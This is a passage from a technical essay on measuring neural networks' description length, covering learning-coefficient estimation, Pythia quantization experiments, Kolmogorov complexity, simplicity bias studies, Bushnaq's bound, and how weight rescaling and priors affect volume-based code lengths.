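The weaker requirement can be far too lenient. For the loss $w_1^2$ at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, which corresponds to square cells 0.2 wide. The strip is only 0.02 wide, so a grid with equal spacing in both directions needs 6.6 bits per weight. A code can achieve the formula's total of 6.6 bits for both weights only by using all of them on $w_1$. Ordinary quantization uses the same spacing in every direction, so it generally needs more bits than the formula gives.

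### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For a large network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when they perturb the trained weights $w^*$ at random. They draw weights near $w^*$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. The estimate is

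$$\hat\lambda \;=\; n\beta\,\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) \;-\; L_n(w^*)\big).$$

If $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the amount of weight space at an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The excess loss then follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. Each quadratic direction contributes a half to $\lambda$, a direction in which the loss grows as $w^4$ contributes a quarter, and a free direction contributes nothing.

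Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of examples, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards $w^*$. This takes about as much computation as a training step. The estimates matched the theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

That test was weaker than it looks because it compared each estimate with the smallest $\lambda$ in the network's whole set of optimal weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this is only a lower bound on the value at a particular point. They constructed points where $\lambda$ is known exactly and used them to compare five samplers. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a large share of the plain Langevin runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. A variant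 that adapts the step size to each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by $\lambda$, which is often what matters in practice.

No theorem explains why the sampling works. Existing proofs of convergence assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate these limits. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the estimator probably has a bias that depends on the step size and lists the size of that bias as an open problem.

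### Quantizing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of $\lambda$ with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were saved at various points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each saved model, they limited the weights to a range that kept the loss low, rounded them to an evenly spaced grid, and looked for the smallest number of grid intervals, $n_q$, at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bent sharply near it, but other tolerances gave similar results. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.5 raises perplexity by 65 percent.

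Models with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed finer grids. Over part of training, the relationship between $\lambda$ and $n_q$ was close to linear, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The fits excluded saved models outside this linear range.

The evidence is weaker than those fits suggest, because both quantities generally rose during training. Plotting $n_q$ against the training step gave similarly shaped curves, so another quantity that rises steadily during training might have fitted about as well. The informal argument also implies a straight line for the number of bits, $\log_2 n_q$, rather than for $n_q$ itself, though the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range.

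The formula greatly underestimates the actual number of bits. The estimates of $\lambda$ were in the hundreds. At a tolerance of 0.5, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is 1, so these estimates give the largest model less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Even a grid with only two values takes one bit per weight. The estimates may be far too low, the tolerance may be too loose for a formula about small tolerances, or the constants that the argument ignores may dominate. Urdshals and colleagues describe the estimates as unrealistic for large networks. They could not use the value of $\beta$ that theory recommends, because it made the sampling unstable. The experiments therefore support using $\lambda$ to rank saved versions of one model, but not to calculate a file size.

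Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher $\lambda$ mostly tolerated less compression, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding noise of equal size to all weights did not do so consistently. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with $\lambda$.

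### Simple programs and short programs

*Simple versus Short* shows that $\lambda$ can differ between two programs with the same length and output. The example is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads a program from a tape. Murfet gives each symbol of the program a small probability $h$ of being misread, so that programs become points in a continuous space with a loss and a learning coefficient.

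If a single misreading of a symbol can make the output wrong, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to $h$. The loss scales as the square of this probability, so it grows as $h^2$ and the symbol adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$. If a wrong output requires at least two misreadings of the symbol, its probability is at most of order $h^2$ and the loss at most of order $h^4$, so the symbol adds at most $1/4$. In general, if the program tolerates any $q$ misreadings of the symbol, the symbol adds at most $1/(2(q+1))$.

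A program can gain such protection by running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote, though this takes longer. The extra instructions may also lengthen the program, so the program with the smallest $\lambda$ need not be the shortest. The learning coefficient therefore differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on program length. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction, and suggests looking at "backup heads" in transformers, which are attention heads that take over when another head fails.

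### Skalse's objection

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A learner's preferences among functions that fit the data depend on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any map that gives an analytic loss, so they cannot show that the preferred functions are simple in the ordinary sense. Skalse adds that results for unlimited data address the wrong problem, because classical learning theory already explains generalization when there is enough data. The puzzle is how networks generalize from limited data.

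To illustrate the first point, Skalse describes a model in which 15 weights determine the five coefficients of a polynomial. One coefficient is a single weight, another is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five. In the corrected version, the coefficient of $x^4$ is the single weight and the constant term is the product of five. The functions $1$ and $x^4$ both fit the data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient, although the constant function is the more natural guess.

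The example needs a small correction. If there are enough data to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ whether or not it is zero, for the same reason that $(w_1w_2)^2$ and $w_1^2$ both have $\lambda = 1/2$. Every polynomial in the family therefore has $\lambda = 5/2$. The functions differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant, so $x^4$ still has more volume at small tolerances. In a model with just two weights, $u^3 + v\,x^4$, $\lambda$ itself differs between the two functions. For the constant function 1, both weights contribute 1/2, so $\lambda = 1$. For $x^4$, the weight $u$ is zero and the loss grows as $u^6$ in that direction, so $u$ contributes only 1/6 and $\lambda = 2/3$.

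In the discussion below the post, Murfet accepts that such models exist but replies that $\lambda$ is meant to measure a function's complexity only relative to a model. It measures how many bits it takes to improve an almost correct setting of the weights, for example from an excess loss of $1/n$ to one of $1/(n+1)$. Adding up these bits as the data grow gives the $\lambda\log n$ in the theorem. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data points can generalize at all, but agrees that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Skalse replies that the criticism was about exactly this gap.

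Skalse and Murfet therefore agree on the mathematics, and both expect a low $\lambda$ to accompany simplicity in real networks. Justifying that expectation requires facts about neural networks that the general theorems don't include. One commenter notes that if a narrow network generated the data, a wider network that fits the data has idle units with free weights, so its $\lambda$ is lower than if the data had required every unit. Skalse replies that this explains good generalization only if small networks closely match the processes that generate real data.

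Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the large-$n$ formula is useful on limited data. The formula worked surprisingly well for fairly small data sets in the toy network with the pentagon and hexagon, but Murfet left open whether it remains informative for large language models and the amounts of data used to train them.

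## The view that only the function's shortest program counts

On the fourth view, a function's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Unlike the other three measures, $K(f)$ doesn't depend on a particular architecture and its weights, so two networks that compute the same function have the same $K(f)$ even if their volume code lengths differ by thousands of bits. Volume is then at best evidence about $K(f)$, since a function with a large volume must have a short program, but a function with a tiny volume may have one too.

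### Programs made of coin flips

The definition of $K(f)$ assumes a fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes $K(f)$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator that lets the new machine run the old one's programs. No algorithm can compute $K(f)$ for every function, but the length of any program that computes $f$ is an upper bound.

Programs are degenerate in the same way as weights, since many different programs produce the same output. We can therefore ask of programs what we asked of weights: does it matter whether we count only the shortest one or all of them? Suppose a universal computer reads a series of coin flips as its program, and no valid program is the beginning of another. Let $P_U(x)$ be the probability that it outputs the string $x$, which could be the list of a function's outputs. The shortest program for $x$ has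 $K(x)$ bits, and the coins spell it out with probability $2^{-K(x)}$, so $P_U(x)$ is at least that large. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the longer programs for $x$ raise the probability by at most a constant factor:

$$2^{-K(x)} \;\le\; P_U(x) \;\le\; 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}.$$

By the coding theorem, the length of the shortest program for $x$ on a universal computer differs from the code length based on all programs for $x$ by at most a constant number of bits that doesn't depend on $x$. Degeneracy therefore makes almost no difference to code length on a universal computer.

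A neural network of fixed size is a much weaker machine, because it always stops after the same number of steps and can compute only some functions. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) show in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that one half of the coding theorem still holds for such machines.

### The ordering of the three lengths

Take a network whose weights lie on a finite grid, with a computable prior $\pi$. For every weight vector $w$ in the fibre of $f$,

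$$K(f) - c \;\le\; -\log_2 P(f) \;\le\; -\log_2 \pi(w).$$

The inequality on the right is the one from the first section: the fibre's prior mass is at least that of any one of its members. To prove the one on the left, we can write a program that turns a function's volume codeword into the function:

1. List every weight setting on the grid and work out which function it computes.
2. Add up the prior probabilities of the settings that share a function. This gives $P(f)$ for every function.
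3. Use a fixed rule to give each function a codeword of $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, rounded up.
4. Read one codeword and output the function it belongs to.

Only the codeword differs from one function to another. The whole program therefore has at most $-\log_2 P(f) + c$ bits, and the shortest program for $f$ cannot be longer. $K(f)$ depends only on a program's length, so the bound holds even though running this program would be impractical for all but very small networks. Even 1,100 weights of 4 bits each have $2^{4400}$ settings.

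The constant $c$ is the length of the description of the architecture, the grid, the prior and the code for the four steps. This description is short for an ordinary network with a Gaussian prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the description of such a network grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs $n$, whereas a typical yes-or-no function of $n$ inputs takes $2^n$ bits to describe. With 20 inputs, that is about a million bits, and $c$ is small by comparison.

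For functions with few inputs, $c$ can make the inequality trivial. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs is a list of 128 bits, so its $K(f)$ is never much above 128. A program that simulates a network and builds a code from it is probably longer than that, which would make $K(f) - c$ negative. Most experiments use such small functions, so they test an empirical pattern that the theorem suggests but doesn't guarantee. Dingle and colleagues admit that the constants are hard to bound, and find it surprising that the pattern holds so well in small systems.

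A complicated map or prior can also make $c$ large. If the prior puts all its probability on the fibre of one function, that function's volume code length is zero, because the prior contains its whole description. In a less extreme case, Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a matrix of 1,024 random entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and recorded the signs of the results as 32 output bits. Over half the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe, whereas an output takes at most 32. When they used matrices in which every row was a shifted copy of the first, random inputs were more likely to produce simple outputs only if the first row was very regular.

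The fourth view also needs an error tolerance for trained networks with continuous outputs. The exact function depends on random detail that initialization and training leave in the weights, so the shortest program that reproduces every output to the last digit may be about as long as the weight file. The useful quantity is the length of the shortest program whose outputs fall within the tolerance.

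### Simple functions with small volume

A function with a small volume in a network's weight space can still have a short description. Nearly every bit of the weights is needed to single out such a function, but its shortest program doesn't have to describe a network. On a universal computer, the shortest program is itself one of the possible inputs, and it alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the probability. In a network, a short program need not correspond to a large region of weight space. The left-hand inequality would hold even for a network that could compute only constant functions and gave every other function, however short its program, a prior mass of zero.

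Copying the input to the output is an example. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every unit in the first layer, and the usual priors treat all inputs alike, so relabelling the inputs leaves a function's prior mass unchanged. The function that copies $n$ bits in order therefore has the same prior mass as one that copies them in any scrambled order. There are $n!$ orders, so each has a prior mass of at most $1/n!$. For 100 bits, the volume code length is at least about 525 bits, however wide or deep the network is. A random order takes about that many bits to describe, but copying in order takes one line of code.

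The program is short because it specifies a rule once and applies it at every position, whereas the network has separate weights for each position. If the network is trained to copy binary numbers and all the training examples are odd, the last bit is always 1. Because the weights are separate, learning to copy the other bits doesn't determine whether the network will copy the last bit or always output 1.

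Recognizing palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, is similar. The network has to compare positions in pairs, and under the same prior every way of pairing the positions is equally probable. An even number $n$ of positions can be paired in $(n-1)(n-3)\cdots 3 \cdot 1$ ways, so for strings of 1,000 bits the volume code length is at least 4,262 bits. The Python expression `x==x[::-1]` recognizes palindromes of any length in 10 characters, or 80 bits, if we count the Python interpreter as part of the constant.

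These bounds depend on the architecture. A recurrent network, which reads its input one position at a time and reuses the same weights at each step, can copy each bit as it arrives, so the number of weights it needs doesn't grow with the length of the string.

Some functions with short programs don't fit into any realistic network. The busy beaver number BB(9) is the largest number of steps that a nine-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take on a blank tape before it stops. A function that adds BB(9) to its input has a short program, which simulates the machine that takes that many steps and counts them. The machine's table of instructions takes about 96 bits. Nobody knows which table is the right one, but $K(f)$ does not depend on whether anyone can find the program. A network would need more output units than there are atoms in the observable universe to write down the answer, so the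 function's prior mass is zero in every network we could build.

### How common the exceptions are

Simple outputs with low probability are common in other systems too. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, examined four: a simple machine that rewrites strings of bits, economic time series from the World Bank, the folding of RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves. In each system, complex outputs always had low probabilities, while the probabilities of simple outputs ranged from high to very low. Sparse sampling did not cause the low values, since the same pattern appears in systems small enough for researchers to try every input. A weak complexity measure cannot explain them either, because a measure that missed a regularity would make a simple output look complex, and so produce apparently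 complex outputs with high probability, the opposite of what was observed.

They then tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. They always picked the simpler output, guessing at random when the two were equally complex, so a useless measure would be right half the time.

| System | Correct, for outputs of random inputs | Correct, for outputs picked evenly |
|---|---|---|
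| String-rewriting machine | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Complexity predicts better when random inputs generate the outputs, because this method rarely selects improbable ones. The 63 percent figure is the most reliable in the last column because Alaskandarani and Dingle sampled the string-rewriting machine thoroughly. The list of known outputs for the other systems was incomplete and probably lacked many of the rarest.

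Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, derive a limit on how far a function's volume code length can exceed its complexity. In terms of networks, suppose the prior is uniform and one weight vector takes $B$ bits, so the fibre of $f$ contains $2^B P(f)$ settings. We can describe any weight vector $w$ in the fibre by first describing $f$ and then giving the position of $w$ in a list of the fibre. The position takes $B + \log_2 P(f)$ bits. Therefore $K(w) \le K(f) + B + \log_2 P(f)$, up to a constant, and rearranging gives

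$$-\log_2 P(f) \;\le\; K(f) + \big[B - K(w)\big] + O(1).$$

The bracket is the number of bits that an ideal compressor could save on $w$. The inequality holds for every $w$ in the fibre, so the least compressible one gives the tightest bound. If any weight vector in the fibre is incompressible, the volume code length is within a constant of $K(f)$. A simple function can therefore have a small volume only if every weight vector that computes it is highly compressible. For example, every weight vector that recognizes palindromes of 1,000 bits must be compressible by more than 4,000 bits, apart from the constants.

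The eight-unit network from the previous sections shows where such regularity comes from. A function that needs two units has a volume code length of about 90.2 bits under the uniform prior. There are about $2^{47}$ such functions, since each is an unordered pair of units with 24 bits of weights each. Most therefore have a $K(f)$ of about 47 bits, given the architecture, which is 43.2 bits less than the volume code length. The gap arises because each of the six idle units must have an outgoing weight of exactly zero. This makes 48 bits of the weight vector predictable, and subtracting the 4.8 bits needed to specify which six units are idle leaves 43.2 bits.

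This argument also limits how often random weights compute one of the exceptions. At most about one weight vector in $2^{\Delta}$ can be compressed by $\Delta$ bits, so the functions whose volume code length exceeds $K(f)$ by at least $\Delta$ bits have a combined prior mass of at most $2^{1-\Delta}$, up to a constant factor. For a gap of 20 bits, that is roughly one random draw of the weights in 500,000, however many such functions there are.

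Dingle and colleagues tested the inequality on RNA folding, the string-rewriting machine and a perceptron (a network without hidden layers) with seven inputs and 3-bit weights. Accounting for the complexity of the inputs made the predicted probabilities clearly more accurate for the first two systems, but helped less with the perceptron. The effect is clear in two RNA structures that both had an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, although one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contained several isolated bonds, which are hard to form, and only very regular sequences produced it.

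For a network with random weights, $K(f)$ and the volume code length are almost always close. This guarantee does not cover functions that people choose because they are useful, such as copying. It covers trained networks only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior mass.

### Random networks with seven inputs

The best-known evidence that the two measures agree comes from the seven-input network of Valle Pérez and colleagues. They drew $10^8$ random weight vectors and compared each function's frequency with its Lempel–Ziv complexity, a stand-in for $K(f)$ based on a common file-compression method. The method reads the list of 128 outputs and cuts it into words, starting a new word whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over forward and backward readings of the list, times $\log_2 128 = 7$. A repetitive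 list has few words and therefore low complexity. A constant function has complexity 7 by definition.

The highest probability of any function at a given level of complexity fell exponentially as complexity rose. Sampling the weights from different distributions made little difference. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, including the size of a simplified logical formula for the function and the share of inputs for which flipping one bit changes the output.

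Functions that give the same answer to nearly every input are simple by any of these measures, but a preference for them doesn't fully explain the network's bias towards simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this indirectly by training networks on functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones. The networks still made more mistakes on new inputs when the function had a higher Lempel–Ziv complexity.

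The sample covers only a small part of the range of volume code lengths. A function needs a probability of around $10^{-8}$ or more to appear in $10^8$ draws, which corresponds to a code length of at most about 27 bits. The average probability over all $2^{128}$ functions corresponds to 128 bits. The experiment therefore shows that the most probable functions are simple, which is the direction the theorem covers. It could not have detected a simple function with a volume code length of 60 bits.

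Lempel–Ziv complexity is also high for some simple functions. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random, so a function based on one has a low $K(f)$ but a high Lempel–Ziv complexity. If networks rarely compute such functions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues expect, they are further examples of simple functions with small volume. They would appear among the complex functions in the plots and seem to confirm the pattern.

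### Weakening the preference for simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment by varying how strongly the prior favours simple functions. They used networks with seven inputs, ten layers of 40 tanh units, and weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is large, such a network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. They again drew $10^8$ weight vectors for each setting.

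As $\sigma_w$ rose from 1 to 8, the preference for simple functions weakened. At $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still an estimated $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, which gives them a volume code length of about 45 bits. Even so, random draws mostly produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is roughly what happened at $\sigma_w = 1$. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity zero.

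The difference also affected learning. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks initialized with $\sigma_w = 8$ made far more mistakes than those initialized with $\sigma_w = 1$. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

Results were similar for 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where the measure of complexity was how close the images lay to points where the network's answer changes. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network made complex functions much more probable. The agreement here is qualitative, because these networks have far too many possible functions to estimate individual prior masses by sampling.

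These results support the fourth view's claim that volume is only evidence. Each function's $K(f)$ is the same under both priors, and the constant $c$ is almost the same, since a program needs only a few extra bits to state a different standard deviation. Yet the volume code lengths of simple functions changed substantially. Volume also depends on the architecture. Mingard and colleagues found that $\sigma_w$ had hardly any effect in ReLU networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that adding layers beyond the second shifted probability towards simpler functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues found that random networks are biased towards a level of complexity that depends on their architecture.

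### Bushnaq's bound

If volume and program length were interchangeable, results about learning with programs would apply to learning with networks. The standard theory of learning with programs is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that averages the predictions of all programs, weighted by prior probability and by how well they have predicted so far. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* is an informal discussion in which Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate whether training a network approximates this method. Lucius argues that simple functions fill exponentially more of weight space, just as they have exponentially more programs. Kaarel and Dmitry's main objection is that gradient descent may be unable to find the functions with the most volume, which concerns training rather than volume.

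*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) turns part of this comparison into a theorem. It assumes that all programs of a fixed length $T$ are equally probable. A program that needs only $k$ bits can leave the other $T-k$ bits free, so it fills a fraction of about $2^{-k}$ of program space. This prior therefore favours short programs without any explicit preference for them, for the same reason that free weights give some functions more volume. A Bayesian learner with this prior has a total loss at most $k$ bits higher than the program's, however many labels it predicts.

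The theorem for networks replaces the count of programs with a volume. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box in weight space, sees inputs one at a time, and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. Its loss on a label is minus $\log_2$ of the probability it gave to that label. Let $w^*$ be any weight vector that predicts well. Let $C(w^*, \varepsilon)$ be minus $\log_2$ of the fraction of the box whose weight vectors give every label, for every possible input, a log-probability within $\varepsilon$ bits of the one from $w^*$. Then, after $N$ labels, the expected losses satisfy

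$$\text{total loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } w^* \;+\; C(w^*, \varepsilon) \;+\; N\varepsilon.$$

In the proof, the probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of labels is an average over the box, so ignoring everything outside the region of equivalent weights can only lower it. Inside the region, each weight vector loses at most $N\varepsilon$ bits more than $w^*$. The region's share of the box adds $C(w^*, \varepsilon)$ bits, which is a volume code length with a tolerance. For example, if $C$ is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 bits and there are a million labels, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than $w^*$, or 0.002 bits per label.

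Unlike the theorems behind the learning coefficient, this one doesn't assume unlimited data or inputs drawn independently from one distribution. It still holds if the learner sees photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. However, it limits only the total loss, and the learner could incur most of the extra 2,000 bits on the first indoor photographs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will handle a new situation well from the start.

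This generality comes with a strict definition of equivalence. The learning coefficient counts weights that predict well on average over the training data, whereas $C(w^*, \varepsilon)$ counts only weights that agree with $w^*$ on every possible input. $C$ therefore seems to be at least as large as the corresponding code length in singular learning theory, although Bushnaq suggests it would tend to be smaller. If $w^*$ predicts the true probabilities exactly, every weight vector that meets the strict condition also meets the average one, so the strict region can't be larger and its code length can't be shorter. Nobody has yet measured $C$ for a real network. Bushnaq asks whether the sampling method used for the learning coefficient could estimate it.

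The theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian learner and relates prediction to volume, but not volume to program length. Bushnaq states the link between volume and program length as two conjectures. According to one, a learner that uses programs does nearly as well as one that uses a network, with an extra loss of at most the length of the architecture's description. This corresponds to the inequality $K(f) - c \le -\log_2 P(f)$, and Bushnaq expects some version of it to be true.

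The other conjecture is the converse, that a learner using a network does nearly as well as one using programs, provided the programs run within fixed limits on time and memory. The extra loss would be the number of bits needed to set up a universal computer inside the network's weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The theorem's definition of a network includes a family of polynomials, which has no obvious way to run programs. In fully connected networks, the volume code length for palindromes grows with the length of the string, while the program stays the same.

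The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal computer, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers, but a simulated program leaves some of the network's weights idle, and these must not disturb the calculation whatever their values. Ensuring this takes additional weights with specific values, just as an idle unit in the eight-unit network needs an outgoing weight of exactly zero. In Bushnaq's attempts, the number of bits needed was always the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than one. With a factor of 1.5, a program of 1,000 bits would need 1,500 bits of weights and one of 10,000 bits would need 15,000, so the difference would exceed any constant once programs were long enough.

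## Whether volume survives a change of weight scale or prior

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) challenges the idea that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat minimum, a point around which the loss rises slowly. It uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units to make such a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. This argument rules out measures of sharpness at a single weight vector. It does not affect the prior mass of the whole fibre, the set of all weight vectors that produce the same function, but that mass depends on the choice of prior.

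### Sharpness at one point

When $w_1$ is positive, the single unit $f(x) = w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$, with $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, is zero for negative inputs and a line with slope $s = w_1w_2$ for positive ones, so the function depends only on the product of the weights. If the target slope is 1 and the loss is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, the curvature in the steepest direction at a minimum is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. This is 4 at the weights (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01).

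Dinh and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be rescaled, without changing its function, so that the steepest curvature at a minimum exceeds any given value, unless the curvature there is zero in every direction. In a deeper network with $r$ non-zero curvatures at the minimum and $n$ weights in its smallest layer, rescaling can raise at least $r - n$ of the curvatures above any given value. Rescaling can also raise another common measure, the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, by bringing the first layer's weights so close to zero that a network with constant output lies within that distance.

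Rescaling only moves a weight vector to another point of the same fibre, and $P(f)$ is the total prior probability of that fibre, so rescaling doesn't change it. Dinh and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same when the weights are expressed in other coordinates, whereas flatness changes. The volume code length is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, equal to the net length of a bits-back message, so it also stays the same under any change of coordinates, provided that the prior is converted along with the weights.

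Local volume is less robust, because it counts only the region that straight lines from one weight vector can reach. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) calculated the area of this region without a prior for a model with two weights and found that it is the same at every scale. This is because stretching one axis and shrinking the other by the same factor preserves both areas and straight lines. They left open whether the result holds in higher dimensions. In general, multiplying a unit's $n_1$ incoming parameters by $\alpha$ and dividing its $n_2$ outgoing weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the volume by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$. For a unit with 1,000 incoming parameters and one outgoing weight, setting $\alpha = 2$ therefore changes the code length by 999 bits. A Gaussian prior adds further dependence on scale. In the one-unit model, $(\sqrt3, \sqrt3)$ and $(10, 0.3)$ both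 give slope 3, but the standard Gaussian density is about $2^{68}$ times as high at the first point as at the second.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, measured how rescaling affects a related quantity, the probability of the training data under a Gaussian prior. The exact probability is an average over all weight vectors, so for a fixed prior it doesn't depend on which one training found. The usual estimate, the Laplace approximation, does depend on it, because it uses only the trained weights and the curvature there. Pal and Rai trained one network to classify images of clothing, rescaled its weights at random in 20 ways that left its function unchanged, and chose a new prior width each time, as the standard method does. The logarithm of the estimated probability varied by 34,700 nats, or about 50,000 bits.

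They also used the estimate to choose between networks with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. When both networks had a standard scaling, the estimate favoured the narrower one. When they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, it favoured the wider one in all 400 comparisons.

### Infinite volume and the Gaussian prior

Leaving out the prior and measuring plain volume over the whole fibre doesn't help. In the one-unit model, the weights whose product lies within $\delta$ of a positive slope $s$ form a strip between two hyperbolas. At each value of $w_1$ the strip is $2\delta/w_1$ wide, so its area is

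$$\int_0^\infty \frac{2\delta}{w_1}\,dw_1 = \infty .$$

Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. They start with a small cube around the minimum in which the loss stays within the tolerance, and rescale it. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can make the cube's volume arbitrarily large. If the numbers are equal, the cube's volume stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many copies that don't overlap, so their total volume is infinite. Plain volume therefore can't rank these minima.

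A prior makes the total finite. If both weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the density of their product is

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\frac12\left(w_1^2 + s^2/w_1^2\right)}\,\frac{dw_1}{|w_1|} = \frac{1}{\pi}\,K_0(|s|),$$

where $K_0$ is a Bessel function, unrelated to the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$. It is finite everywhere except at zero, where it rises logarithmically, and it falls roughly exponentially for large slopes. Half of this density belongs to positive $w_1$.

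When the prior's standard deviation is 1, $K_0$ is 2.427 at a slope of 0.1 and 0.0347 at a slope of 3. The ratio is about 70, so the slope of 3 takes about 6.1 bits more. With a tolerance of 0.01, the code lengths are 7.0 bits for the slope of 0.1 and 13.1 bits for the slope of 3. If the standard deviation is 2, the density is proportional to $K_0(|s|/4)$, the code lengths become 8.4 and 11.0 bits, and the difference shrinks to about 2.6 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the difference grows to about 19 bits.

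The smaller slope has the shorter code in all three cases, but in a network with two units, changing the prior's standard deviation can reverse the ranking. Suppose one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, and each slope must be accurate to within 0.001. One function has slopes of 5 and 0.01, and the other has two slopes of 1.5. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the second function's code is 1.4 bits shorter. If it is 2, the first function's code is 0.4 bits shorter. Volume is well defined once the prior is fixed, but until then there may be no answer to which function is simpler.

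### Using the initialization distribution

Scherlis and Belrose take the prior from the distribution that sets the network's initial weights. This guarantees a finite volume, whereas they found that some regions around real networks have infinite plain volume. The initialization distribution is also a reasonable choice because a complete description of the learning procedure has to include it anyway. With this prior, the code length measures how unlikely a newly initialized network would be to behave like the trained one.

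Engineers usually choose the scale of the initial weights to make training fast and stable, not to measure complexity. If two teams initialize the same architecture at different scales and both learn the same function, they will assign it different code lengths. The differences can be large in deep networks, as they were in the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues.

A mixture of priors can remove most of the dependence on scale. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on 16 possible standard deviations and use the average of the 16 Gaussian priors. Any set of weights then has at least one sixteenth of the mass it has under the Gaussian that gives it the most, so its code is at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits longer than under that Gaussian. Choosing a separate scale for each of 50 layers would add at most 200 bits, which is negligible for a network with millions of weights. The prior's shape must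 still be chosen, including whether it gives extra probability to weights of exactly zero, as the sparse prior for the eight-unit network did.

### Using the learning coefficient

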